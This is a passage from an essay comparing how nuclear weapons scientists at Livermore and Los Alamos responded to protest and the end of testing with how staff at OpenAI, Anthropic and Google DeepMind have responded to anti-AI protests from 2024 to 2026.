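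Lawrence West used the phrase "weapons of life" in direct answer to the Pope's appeal to scientists, so criticism affected his choice of words. But criticism can't explain O Group's choice of weapon, because the X-ray laser had already looked promising in a nuclear test fifteen months before the first mass blockade. The Catholic meetings on deterrence are better evidence of a change in how scientists justified what they did. They gave some Livermore scientists a regular place to discuss the ethics of their work, although the main prompt was a debate within their church rather than the protests at the gate.

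### Research on condemned work

Management researchers have studied the same problem in other occupations, using the term "dirty work" for jobs that society considers physically, socially or morally tainted. In *How can you do it?*, Ashforth and Kreiner (1999) try to explain the puzzling finding, in most research, that this stigma doesn't damage workers' self-esteem. They argue that stigma encourages a strong culture among the workers, which protects them. This culture helps workers give their job a worthier meaning, adjust the standards for judging it and focus on its more attractive parts. It also helps them choose flattering comparisons and give less weight to what outsiders think. Weapons scientists did all of this, for example when they compared themselves favorably with the designers of conventional weapons.

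The theory suggests that the blockades would have strengthened these habits. Nobody seems to have tested this on weapons staff, and there are reasons to doubt that protest created the habits. Livermore had its secrecy, its apprenticeships and its belief in deterrence long before the protests. Los Alamos appears to have had smaller protests, yet its staff defended deterrence in much the same words. If protest had produced these justifications, one would expect Livermore's to differ more from those at Los Alamos. The comparison is rough because Scoles, who noticed the similarity, was writing some forty years after the blockades, and because the national debate reached every site. A better test would have compared Livermore's weapons staff with its energy researchers, who met the same blockades but had less to defend.

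Other researchers study threats to an organization's identity, meaning events that make members question what kind of place they work for. Elsbach and Kramer studied business schools after *Business Week* ranked them in 1992. Members who felt the ranking threatened their school's identity emphasized other categories in which the school did well. Elsbach told Gleason (1996), in *Finding the right pond; key to surviving identity threats*, that such tactics were mostly "proactive, rather than defensive." Livermore's Earth Day exhibit, which emphasized environmental research, looks like the same tactic. But members of a poorly ranked business school still agree with the magazine that it should be a good business school, whereas many demonstrators objected to Livermore because it was good at designing bombs.

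*Responding to Organizational Identity Threats* (2006), a long-term study, found that leaders drew on an organization's existing culture to work out what it stood for when its surroundings changed. This fits Los Alamos after nuclear testing ended better than Livermore during the blockades. Demonstrators could tell a weapons designer that his work was wrong, but the designer still had that work and colleagues who admired it.

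### The peace camp at Seneca

Protest can also turn people against the protesters, as it did in upstate New York in the summer of 1983. Thousands of women came to a camp beside the Seneca Army Depot, where they believed the army stored nuclear weapons (Krasniewicz, *Nuclear Summer*, 1992). They hoped to stop a shipment of missiles to Europe. Some residents formed a committee called United for a Strong America, and others heckled the women and waved flags at them.

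The worst clash came on 30 July, when about 75 women set out to walk from Seneca Falls to the depot. A crowd of 300 to 400 people stopped them at a bridge in Waterloo, and the women sat down in a circle to calm the situation and protect themselves. Police arrested 53 of the women, along with two local men, one of whom was carrying a rifle. The authorities held the women in an elementary school for five days before a court dismissed the charges.

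Much of the residents' anger had little to do with missiles, so it does not prove that protest hardens the people it targets. Residents complained that the women would not fly the American flag on the Fourth of July, that they accepted lesbianism and kept men out of the camp, and that policing them would raise taxes. They also feared that the women would close the depot in a county that already had high unemployment. George Chandler said something similar about jobs at Los Alamos, but Livermore's scientists made no similar complaints to reporters about flags or sexuality. Some of those scientists had been demonstrators themselves, and a blockade lasted a day or two, whereas the camp lasted all summer.

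Krasniewicz thought the disagreements within each group may have upset people even more than the quarrel between the groups. One person arrested on the bridge was a Waterloo woman who had sat down with the marchers to support their right to walk through her town. A confrontation can therefore bring out dissent in a community just when it seems most united. Weapons scientists had less chance to learn that their colleagues disagreed, since they mostly thought about ethics on their own. The book is about the camp and its neighbors, so it can't show whether the depot's employees became more attached to their work.

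### Losing the nuclear test

The end of the Cold War hurt morale at the laboratories far more visibly than any demonstration had. *Representing Time* (McNamara, 2002) reports that the government canceled all its orders for new nuclear weapons in June 1992. On 23 September, Los Alamos exploded a device in a test called Divider. Congress stopped the program soon afterwards, leaving half-built experiments hanging above the Nevada desert. *Without Testing* (Martz, 2014) adds that more than half of the old weapons complex closed permanently in the ten years after production ended.

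The Los Alamos Study Group estimates that the laboratories lost about a third of their weapons designers between 1989 and 1994. Los Alamos cut its workforce from roughly 15,600 to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. Over four years it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left. A geophysicist quoted by McNamara remembered people saying that nobody would be able to sell a house there, so "just leave it and walk." Gusterson told Dreifus that scientists talked about being thrown away, and that one put a "Will work for food" sign on his office door.

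These departures don't measure doubt, because many of those who left retired or lost their jobs. They do illustrate the scientists' greatest fear, which Gusterson told MIT News was of disappearing as a community. Protesters had been asking for something close to that since the 1970s, and for a few years the government seemed about to do it.

Stockpile stewardship gave the laboratories a new job. Staff examine aging warheads for defects and replace worn parts. They study how a bomb implodes, using X-ray machines and underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion. At Livermore, the National Ignition Facility's laser creates some of the extreme conditions inside a weapon. Supercomputers simulate the whole explosion, and scientists check the simulations against these experiments and the records of old tests. Every year the laboratories must certify that each type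 of warhead would still work. Masco, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, described the designers, who had once rushed from one new weapon to the next, as "gerontologists" trying to stop the old ones from aging.

Gusterson's interviewees belonged to three generations, and the end of nuclear testing affected each differently. The oldest had watched bombs explode in the open air, the next had tested theirs only underground, and the youngest arrived too late for any test. According to MIT News, the argument over a test ban divided Livermore by age. Older scientists insisted that testing a bomb meant exploding it, while younger ones believed that machines could simulate part of the process. Yet the young felt what Gusterson called a "forlorn wistfulness" at having missed something important. Some designers began camping at the Nevada site on weekends.

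The older designers had practical worries as well. Much of their knowledge was tacit, learned by doing and impossible to write down fully. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi suggested that a lasting halt to testing might partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, as the people with this knowledge retired. A senior Los Alamos designer whom McNamara calls Robert pointed out that weapons design had no bar exam, because nuclear tests had always shown who was competent. "Now who certifies the experts," he asked, and who would certify their replacements? A retired designer told Gusterson that a beginner with a computer code was like a drunk driver, wrongly confident in his own judgment.

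Los Alamos responded in the late 1990s with TITANS, a two-year classified course for new designers that ended in a thesis and an oral examination by senior colleagues. The lecturers mixed physics with stories of famous successes and embarrassing failures. One young physicist told McNamara, "I'm learning the lore." McNamara saw more enthusiasm among these recruits than Gusterson had found at Livermore, where one scientist compared stockpile maintenance to "polishing turds." Some of the test veterans at Los Alamos described themselves to her as dinosaurs, and few of those working to preserve the old skills believed the country could do without testing forever. But all the weapons experts she met, old and young, were strongly committed to maintaining the deterrent.

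The security investigations came during this recovery. In 1999 Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a scientist suspected of spying for China, who eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secrets. The next year, two hard drives containing weapons data went missing for several weeks. McNamara reports that the concern over electronic security weakened efforts to store the old designers' knowledge on computers, but she doesn't measure the effect on morale. It was probably considerable, because scientists could ignore demonstrators who questioned their motives but not a government that could take away the clearance certifying them as trustworthy.

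Morale at Los Alamos likewise slumped in 2005 as a change of management approached. Pay, status and trust came from the employer and the government, so it makes sense that bad news from them hurt most.

### Did protest end nuclear testing?

A movement can change the work physicists do by changing the law, even if it persuades none of them. Whether the anti-nuclear movement did this is a separate question from whether it changed anyone's mind at the laboratories.

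In *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban*, David Cortright (2025) argues that it did. After the House of Representatives passed only a weak resolution for a nuclear freeze in 1983, campaigners concentrated on ending nuclear tests, a more concrete goal. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, and a petition asking the United States to join him gathered more than a million signatures in three months. Thousands of people went to Nevada to commit civil disobedience. In 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to cut off money for all but the smallest tests. It passed similar measures in the next two years, but the Senate blocked them each time.

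Mike Kopetski, a congressman from Oregon who had taken part in the Nevada protests, helped lead the final attempt to halt nuclear testing in 1992. The Senate passed its version by 68 to 26. The measure halted testing for nine months, allowed up to fifteen tests after that for limited purposes, and ended testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. The sponsors attached it to a spending bill with money for Texas, the home state of President George H. W. Bush. Bush, who was running for reelection, signed the bill reluctantly.

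One argument for other causes is that the Senate refused a test ban while the movement was at its height and accepted one after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when the United States had little need for new warheads. *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) also points to a French moratorium and to pressure from countries without nuclear weapons, whose complaints about the lack of a test ban had wrecked most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences over twenty years. Mark Hatfield, the Republican who led the effort in the Senate, had seen Hiroshima as a young naval officer a month after the bombing, so he already knew what nuclear weapons did without hearing it from demonstrators.

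Protesters were partly responsible for some of these other causes. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2019) describes how public anger in Kazakhstan, after an underground test leaked radioactivity in February 1989, forced the Soviet government to close its main test site. The Soviets moved their testing to the Arctic, where they carried out one more test before international protests and the next moratorium. Western campaigners may have influenced Moscow too. In an interview with Spencer (1995), in *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, von Hippel agreed that their effect on Soviet policy would be easier to demonstrate than their effect on Western policy.

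In *How to Save the World*, David Meyer explains that protest's influence is hard to establish because officials rarely admit it. Researchers therefore have to look for policy changes that they can't easily explain without protest. Meyer credits the freeze movement with pushing President Reagan to call nuclear war unwinnable and to return to arms control, which in his view gave Gorbachev room for reform.

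Most plausibly, the movement got a test ban onto the agenda of Congress and kept it there, and the end of the Cold War brought the votes needed to pass it. Without years of campaigning, there might have been no bill ready in 1992. But there is little basis for crediting the Livermore blockades in particular, which happened nine years earlier and were mostly about disarmament in general.

#### Paying the laboratories not to test

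The moratorium might still have been temporary. In May 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, to approve all fifteen tests that the law allowed. She called a two-day meeting and invited outside experts to argue with the laboratory directors. One of the experts, von Hippel, thinks he may have been invited because of a memo against testing. Daniel Ellsberg, whom police had arrested at Livermore in 1982, had circulated it within the new administration. Von Hippel suggested also inviting Ray Kidder, the Livermore physicist who had requested a study of the same question eleven years earlier, without success.

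Kidder and von Hippel argued that the laboratories had no specific defects to investigate. Gusterson interviewed ten of the people present and reports in *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* (Institute for Advanced Study) that everyone agreed the meeting went badly for the directors. According to von Hippel, the director of Sandia then said, in effect, that if the laboratories got as much money for not testing as they had for testing, they "could see it your way." In July Clinton extended the moratorium.

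The laboratories benefited from this bargain. Livermore, which some officials had considered redundant, got its giant laser. By 2019 spending on nuclear weapons was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80 percent. Von Hippel doesn't attribute all of the increase to stewardship, but the increase resembles what happened after the 1963 treaty, when testing moved underground and the number of tests rose. Meyer concludes that arms control has helped to protect the arms race from its opponents.

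The moratorium also produced the best-documented change of opinion at Livermore. In the late 1980s the laboratory insisted that nobody could be sure of the weapons without testing them. Within a decade it was saying that they could be, and Gusterson was struck by how it had built a consensus among its staff around this "180-degree shift in position." Some designers may have changed their minds because the new experiments were convincing, and others because their jobs now depended on it. On his last visit to Livermore before writing the essay, designers told Gusterson they had great confidence in the stockpile. Kidder did not share their confidence. He had wanted the country to replace old warheads with identical copies, whereas stewardship allowed the designs to change gradually and relied on scientists' judgment that they would still work.

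In autumn 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons again. His energy secretary said no nuclear explosions were planned "at this time." Cortright estimated that preparing the Nevada site would take eighteen months or more, and urged activists to use the delay to organize.

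## Protests at AI companies and how their staff responded

The demonstrators at Livermore mostly wanted governments or the university to change course, and they made few demands of individual employees. People who protest at AI companies often speak to the staff directly, and some have chanted "Quit your job!" outside the door. Since 2024, they have mainly targeted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models.

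Many of the protesters fear artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans." Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the small Bay Area group Stop AI, told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that nobody could prove such a system would stay safe forever. He pointed out that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. OpenAI says it is developing AGI to benefit all of humanity.

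### Stop AI's blockades and the trial

According to PauseAI US, an older group that protests only legally, Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Stop AI lists three early blockades in a notice about a planned trial. Its members blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on 12 September 2024, and the entrance to another on 24 September and 21 October. All three were on weekdays, so some employees probably had to find a way past, but there is no known account of what they did.

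On 22 February 2025, Reichstadter chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut and sat down in front of them with several others. OpenAI called 911. According to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police offered to let the group continue protesting on the public sidewalk a few feet away. The protesters refused, so officers cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade may not have delayed anybody, unlike the Livermore blockade of June 1982, which left employees sitting in their cars on a Monday morning.

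Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn faced misdemeanor charges for their protests. Kaufmyn had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for over forty years. The three readily admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business, and said they wanted a trial to publicize the danger. In November 2025 a member of their defense team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during an onstage interview. A month later police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again, apparently for breaching a court order, and he was jailed without bond.

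Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, the defense that a person may break the law to prevent a greater harm, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four counts, including trespassing and interfering with a business. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that jurors were not persuaded that her fear of AI justified breaking the law. They could have shared that fear and still convicted her, because a necessity defense generally requires an immediate danger and no lawful way to prevent it.

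Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, compared with the eight that the Livermore blockaders of 1983 negotiated. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) leaves out Reichstadter's time in jail before trial, but Kaufmyn may well be the first person to serve a sentence for protesting AI.

OpenAI did not respond to KQED's questions about the case. Its silence and the 911 call were company decisions, and neither shows what employees thought of the protesters at the door.

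### Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and began a hunger strike. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) lists his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. Amodei had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

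Days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked the company to halt development if its competitors did the same. Within about a week he had fainted and ended his fast on the advice of two doctors, while Sheremet continued.

Both men appealed to staff as well as management. Reichstadter's statement, posted online as *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, called on the company's "management, directors and employees" to stop. On a video call he told Sheremet the biblical story of Sodom, which God agreed to spare if ten righteous people were found there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

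A commenter under the statement gave a more practical reason for choosing Anthropic, arguing that many of its employees cared about safety, so a hunger striker at the entrance would cause more debate inside than at a company that cared less. This is plausible, but nobody has published evidence of such a debate. The commenter also thought Anthropic's leaders were more likely than OpenAI's to meet Reichstadter. He gave the lobby guard a letter for Amodei on the first day and ended his strike after 30 days without a reply.

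The San Francisco Standard describes a visit from a fellow activist but no conversation with an Anthropic employee. The only recorded act of kindness from someone who worked in the building was a bottle of water that a construction worker gave Reichstadter, according to Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*.

The only evidence of staff support for the London protest comes from Trazzi. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, which announced his documentary about the protest, he wrote that the protest had "received internal support from employees at DeepMind." No DeepMind employee is known to have confirmed this publicly, and Trazzi was promoting a film about his own protest. He may still be right, since employees who agreed with him could have had good reasons to tell him so privately.

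### The security alert of November 2025

On the morning of 21 November 2025, San Francisco police received a call about a man allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. The company told its employees in the city to stay inside. According to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, the internal communications team wrote on Slack that someone "from StopAI" had expressed interest in physically harming employees, and posted three pictures of him. A senior member of the security team later wrote that there was no sign of "active threat activity." Employees were told to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothing with the company's logo.

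KQED reported that the authorities believed the threats came from Kirchner. Stop AI said publicly that he had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing him access to money. It added that he had renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. The group had expelled him, informed the police and taken steps to warn the companies, though it knew of no specific threat. Hours before the alert, Kirchner had posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. His whereabouts were unknown, and a judge issued a warrant that day because he had missed a court hearing in the blockade case.

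The protesters had themselves raised the alarm about one of their founders, who had already left the group when OpenAI's staff read that he was "from StopAI." But the group's statement ended with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, thought this was inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared that Stop AI's co-founder might hurt them.

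PauseAI US quickly pointed out that it was a separate organization. Its volunteers sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. At its protests, it turns away signs with imagery such as blood, and one volunteer makes sure nobody blocks the sidewalk.

An employee looking out of an office window can't see any of this. Employees who have just received photographs of a suspect have reason to hurry past every protester, including the volunteer keeping the sidewalk clear. Hiding their badges also makes conversation less likely, because protesters can't easily recognize them. Unlike Livermore's employees, who worked behind a fence with guards at the gate, OpenAI's walk out onto a city street.

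Fear of violence can also change how people hear an argument. Reichstadter told The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic's technology put his children's lives at risk. That sounds like a plea from a man weakened by hunger, but after a threat, an employee might hear it as a reason someone could give for attacking him. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* extends the worry to the whole movement and urges readers to examine how "abstract fears of technology" become threats against the people building it. One man whose own group reported him to the police is weak evidence about everyone else who shares his fears. But employees could reject Techdirt's argument and still be wary, since they can't tell which protester might be dangerous.

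Nobody had asked employees their opinion of peaceful protesters before the alert, so we don't know how much it changed their views. Employees have also been told to stay away for other reasons. In August 2026, Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home because its security guards might go on strike, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*.

### Marches and sit-ins in 2026

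In early March 2026, about three dozen people protested at OpenAI's headquarters against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had just replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier. Protesters had chalked "Quit your job!" on the street. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* is the closest thing to an eyewitness account of employees. It describes a handful of people going in and out, "studiously avoiding eye contact." The reporter assumed that they were employees but did not speak to them.

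Most people avoid eye contact when strangers shout at them, so the employees could have been embarrassed, afraid, in disagreement or in a hurry. Their reaction doesn't show that they were indifferent to the contract. In a leaked memo, Amodei claimed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because "they cared about placating employees." He was attacking a competitor and soon apologized for the memo's tone, but if he was right, OpenAI's managers were worrying about staff opinion several days before this protest.

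The protesters were hardly hostile to AI itself. Most of those the reporter met used it regularly, and several were loyal to Claude, Anthropic's model. One organizer, who wore a cardboard robot mask, had worked in tech and knew people at the big AI companies.

The larger marches protested the race to build more powerful systems. Organizers said up to 500 people had marched to the offices of DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta the week before the Pentagon protest. Later in March a group called Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to Elon Musk's xAI. Futurism reported that Trazzi, by then an organizer, called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. On 11 July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). That was a Saturday too, so the marchers probably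 met few of the people whose work they wanted to stop.

In August, protesters got inside two OpenAI offices. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that about 13 students occupied the Washington office for two hours before being removed. That Friday, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of the office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*).

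The protest of 20 October was aimed more at Congress. Irreplaceable, founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions, held rallies in 50 American cities to demand a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress could set rules. About two dozen people came to OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). One sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers."

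#### The day Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Some wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic had itself warned in its paperwork for the offering that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

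Around noon, dozens of demonstrators sat or stood in the doorway, and private guards failed to persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Police arrested four people at about half past two. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that one was Reichstadter. Officers then formed a wall in front of the door. The four were to be released with a ticket and a court date.

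Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who had visited Reichstadter during his hunger strike the year before, helped block the entrance. She called the building "a crime scene." Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety research group Palisade Research, wanted governments to forbid companies from developing technology that the companies themselves said would endanger everyone.

At the Nasdaq exchange in New York, police arrested at least four more people that day. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic's IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) explains that the organizers there were mainly worried about pension savings if the AI boom collapsed.

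Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who had resigned publicly in September, took part in the San Francisco protest. Nobody seems to have recorded how current employees got past the sit-in or what they said about it. The offering presumably made many of them rich on paper that day, which must have made it harder to persuade them to stop their work.

| Date | Place | Protesters | Known reaction of current employees | Source |
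|---|---|---|---|---|
| September and October 2024 | OpenAI, three blockades | no figure | none | Stop AI |
| 22 February 2025 (Saturday) | OpenAI | no figure | none; offices closed | KQED |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | 1 hunger striker | none | The San Francisco Standard |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 hunger strikers | private support, according to Trazzi | *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* |
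| Early March 2026 | OpenAI | about three dozen | probable employees avoided eye contact | Platformer |
| March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | no figure | none | Futurism |
| 11 July 2026 (Saturday) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | hundreds | none | Hunter |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI, Washington | about 13 | none | Wilkins |
| 14 August 2026 | OpenAI, Bellevue | no figure | none | Bishop |
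| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI | about two dozen | none | KQED |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic | over 100 | none | KQED |

### The missing research on AI staff

The evidence about employees is therefore limited to one reporter's glimpse of people who probably worked at OpenAI and one protester's claim about DeepMind. Even if both are accurate, we can learn little from them about the thousands of people these companies employ. Reporters at a protest tend to interview the protesters. Employees may have replied to the protesters online, argued about them over lunch or taken a leaflet without any journalist noticing.

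Nobody appears to have published an interview study or ethnography of how frontier AI staff see the people protesting against them. Gusterson's *Nuclear Rites* is an ethnography of Livermore, but he moved there four years after the last mass blockade and published the book nine years after that. On a similar timetable, a comparable study of OpenAI or Anthropic would not appear for years.

A researcher could learn something sooner by surveying employees before and after a march announced in advance, and asking staff at an office with no protest the same questions. Researchers who studied Livermore never had such a comparison. The march would have to be on a weekday, and employees would have to be willing to answer. Those who volunteered might be unusually sympathetic to the protesters or unusually annoyed by them.

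## How AI company staff compare with weapons scientists

AI company employees have told reporters almost nothing about the protesters outside their offices, but many have discussed their own work in public posts, anonymous interviews and resignation letters. They justify that work much as the weapons scientists did. The two groups differ most in how they see the danger. Weapons scientists trusted that nobody would use their weapons, while many AI researchers say publicly that their technology could kill everyone.

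Much of the evidence comes from two sets of interviews, neither of which was about protesters. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. The interviewers had invited 182 people, so those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, has held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the same companies, which she described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. She doesn't say how many researchers she spoke to, and some were her friends.

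### Why people join

Few of Gusterson's interviewees had planned to design bombs, and some came to believe in the work only after they arrived. AI researchers seem more often to believe in their work before they join. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the frontier companies. According to Sun, the most common justification among researchers at these companies is that AI will end disease, make goods cheap and free people from demeaning jobs. Weapons designers could promise only to prevent a catastrophe, which is a less exciting reason to take a job.

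Money is also a motive, partly because of what these people expect AI to do. Sun met young workers who feared being stuck in a "permanent underclass" once machines could do most jobs, and who wanted shares in an AI company as protection. A doctoral student at Berkeley told her that about half the student's cohort had decided to graduate early to get jobs at the companies.

After resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had trained AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, told TIME he thought many people at OpenAI were there "just for money" or hadn't considered the stakes. The Bhutanese reprinted the interview as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. Donald King, the administrator who quit Livermore, had said much the same about his colleagues. People who leave may be too harsh in judging the motives of those who stay.

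### The less careful rival

Many of the researchers Sun met believed that somebody would build very powerful AI whatever they did. She summarized their attitude as "If I don't do it, they're going to do it." An Anthropic employee might worry about the consequences of her work and still reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on without her, so she could at least help make a safer product. The Los Alamos engineer who told Rosenthal that the Russians and the Chinese were building bombs at full speed reasoned the same way, but added that this was probably a cop-out.

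This argument works only if the rival is frightening. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China," which could help justify pushing ahead. Unlike American weapons scientists, who had little chance to compare their laboratories with Soviet ones, Coxon had worked for two competing AI companies, and he concluded that neither was acting responsibly.

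Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 and that the company has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. But employees of any AI company can argue that theirs is more careful than the others, and they can't all be right.

Some critics doubt that conscientious insiders make much difference. In a personal essay on AI and the atom bomb, Spicker writes that physics students usually learn from the Manhattan Project that the decision was going to be made anyway and that it was better to have principled scientists in the room. He believed this for a long time but is now "less sure of it." A contributor to *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied more bluntly to people who stay in the hope that a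 company's internal politics will improve, saying that everyone had already seen which way those politics move under competitive pressure.

### Secrecy, pay and the next job

The government could prosecute a weapons scientist for revealing secrets, whereas AI companies mostly rely on contracts. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, had refused to sign although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the publicity. Weeks later, thirteen people, most of them from OpenAI, signed an open letter complaining that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns, as reported in The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection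 on AI safety is not enough*.

Some AI staff now criticize their employers more freely than most weapons scientists could. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote publicly that the company did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Anthropic is not known to have punished Hubinger, whereas Los Alamos had James Doyle's article classified after the laboratory's own reviewers had cleared it. Coxon told TIME that people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, but that fear of leaks made frank discussion difficult at OpenAI.

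Secrecy at AI companies could also increase. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best systems for AI research to themselves, partly to stop competitors from using them. Company employees would then know about dangers that outsiders could not examine, as weapons designers at Livermore did.

DeWitt's colleagues had high salaries and a generous pension, but their pensions did not grow when the country ordered more warheads. AI company employees own shares, so they profit if their company wins the race. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" because he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI.

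Weapons scientists had few other places to use their skills, and Gusterson described them as having mortgaged their careers. AI researchers can easily change employers. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining about its attitude to safety, and now works at Anthropic. Coxon made the same move in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts earnest but concluded that no company could do this work responsibly, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by Common Dreams.

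This makes resigning easier, but it also lets people leave a company and keep doing the same kind of work. Roy Woodruff did so when he moved from Livermore to Los Alamos, though that was the only other laboratory he could choose. A researcher unhappy with one AI company can try several more before having to ask whether the work itself is wrong.

### How close staff are to the protesters

Some of the protesters resemble the AI companies' staff. Michaël Trazzi, one of the hunger strikers, had been an AI researcher, and Wynd Kaufmyn, the convicted blockader, had taught computer science. Scientists and protesters at Livermore also had similar schooling, but they mostly disagreed about deterrence, whereas an AI safety researcher and a hunger striker may agree about the danger of AI and have read the same books about it.

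Sun calls another group of AI's opponents "AI populists." They include labor advocates, social conservatives and environmentalists, and they see AI as one more case of a few rich people taking control at everyone else's expense. They are less interested in how the technology works, and most don't know anyone at an AI company whom they could ask to worry about it. Sun thinks that protesting against data centers and booing at graduations are not the smartest ways to make AI safer, but that these people feel they have no other ways.

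Sun has also found that "doomer" is the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley's startup circles. The insult has less force inside the frontier companies, which employ many people who fit the description. The AI safety community, which has members both inside and outside these companies, is therefore probably the nearest equivalent of the churches that troubled Livermore's Christians. Employees would find its criticism harder to dismiss than protests by strangers.

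### What staff believe about the danger

Gusterson's interviewees had been certain that nobody would ever use their weapons. By contrast, Hubinger replied publicly to Coxon's resignation that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate."

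The fear is mostly that once AI can do the work of AI researchers, progress might become too fast for people to control. Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and 18 thought it would make other risks worse.

These figures don't show what a typical employee thinks. Hubinger, Marks and Benton chose to work on safety, which presupposes a danger. Academics in the study by Field and colleagues were more skeptical of explosive progress than company researchers were. Sun reports only that the belief that AI has something like a 10 percent chance of killing everybody is "not an uncommon belief" among company researchers. The companies also employ salespeople, lawyers and product engineers, whose opinions nobody has collected.

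#### Whether they mean it

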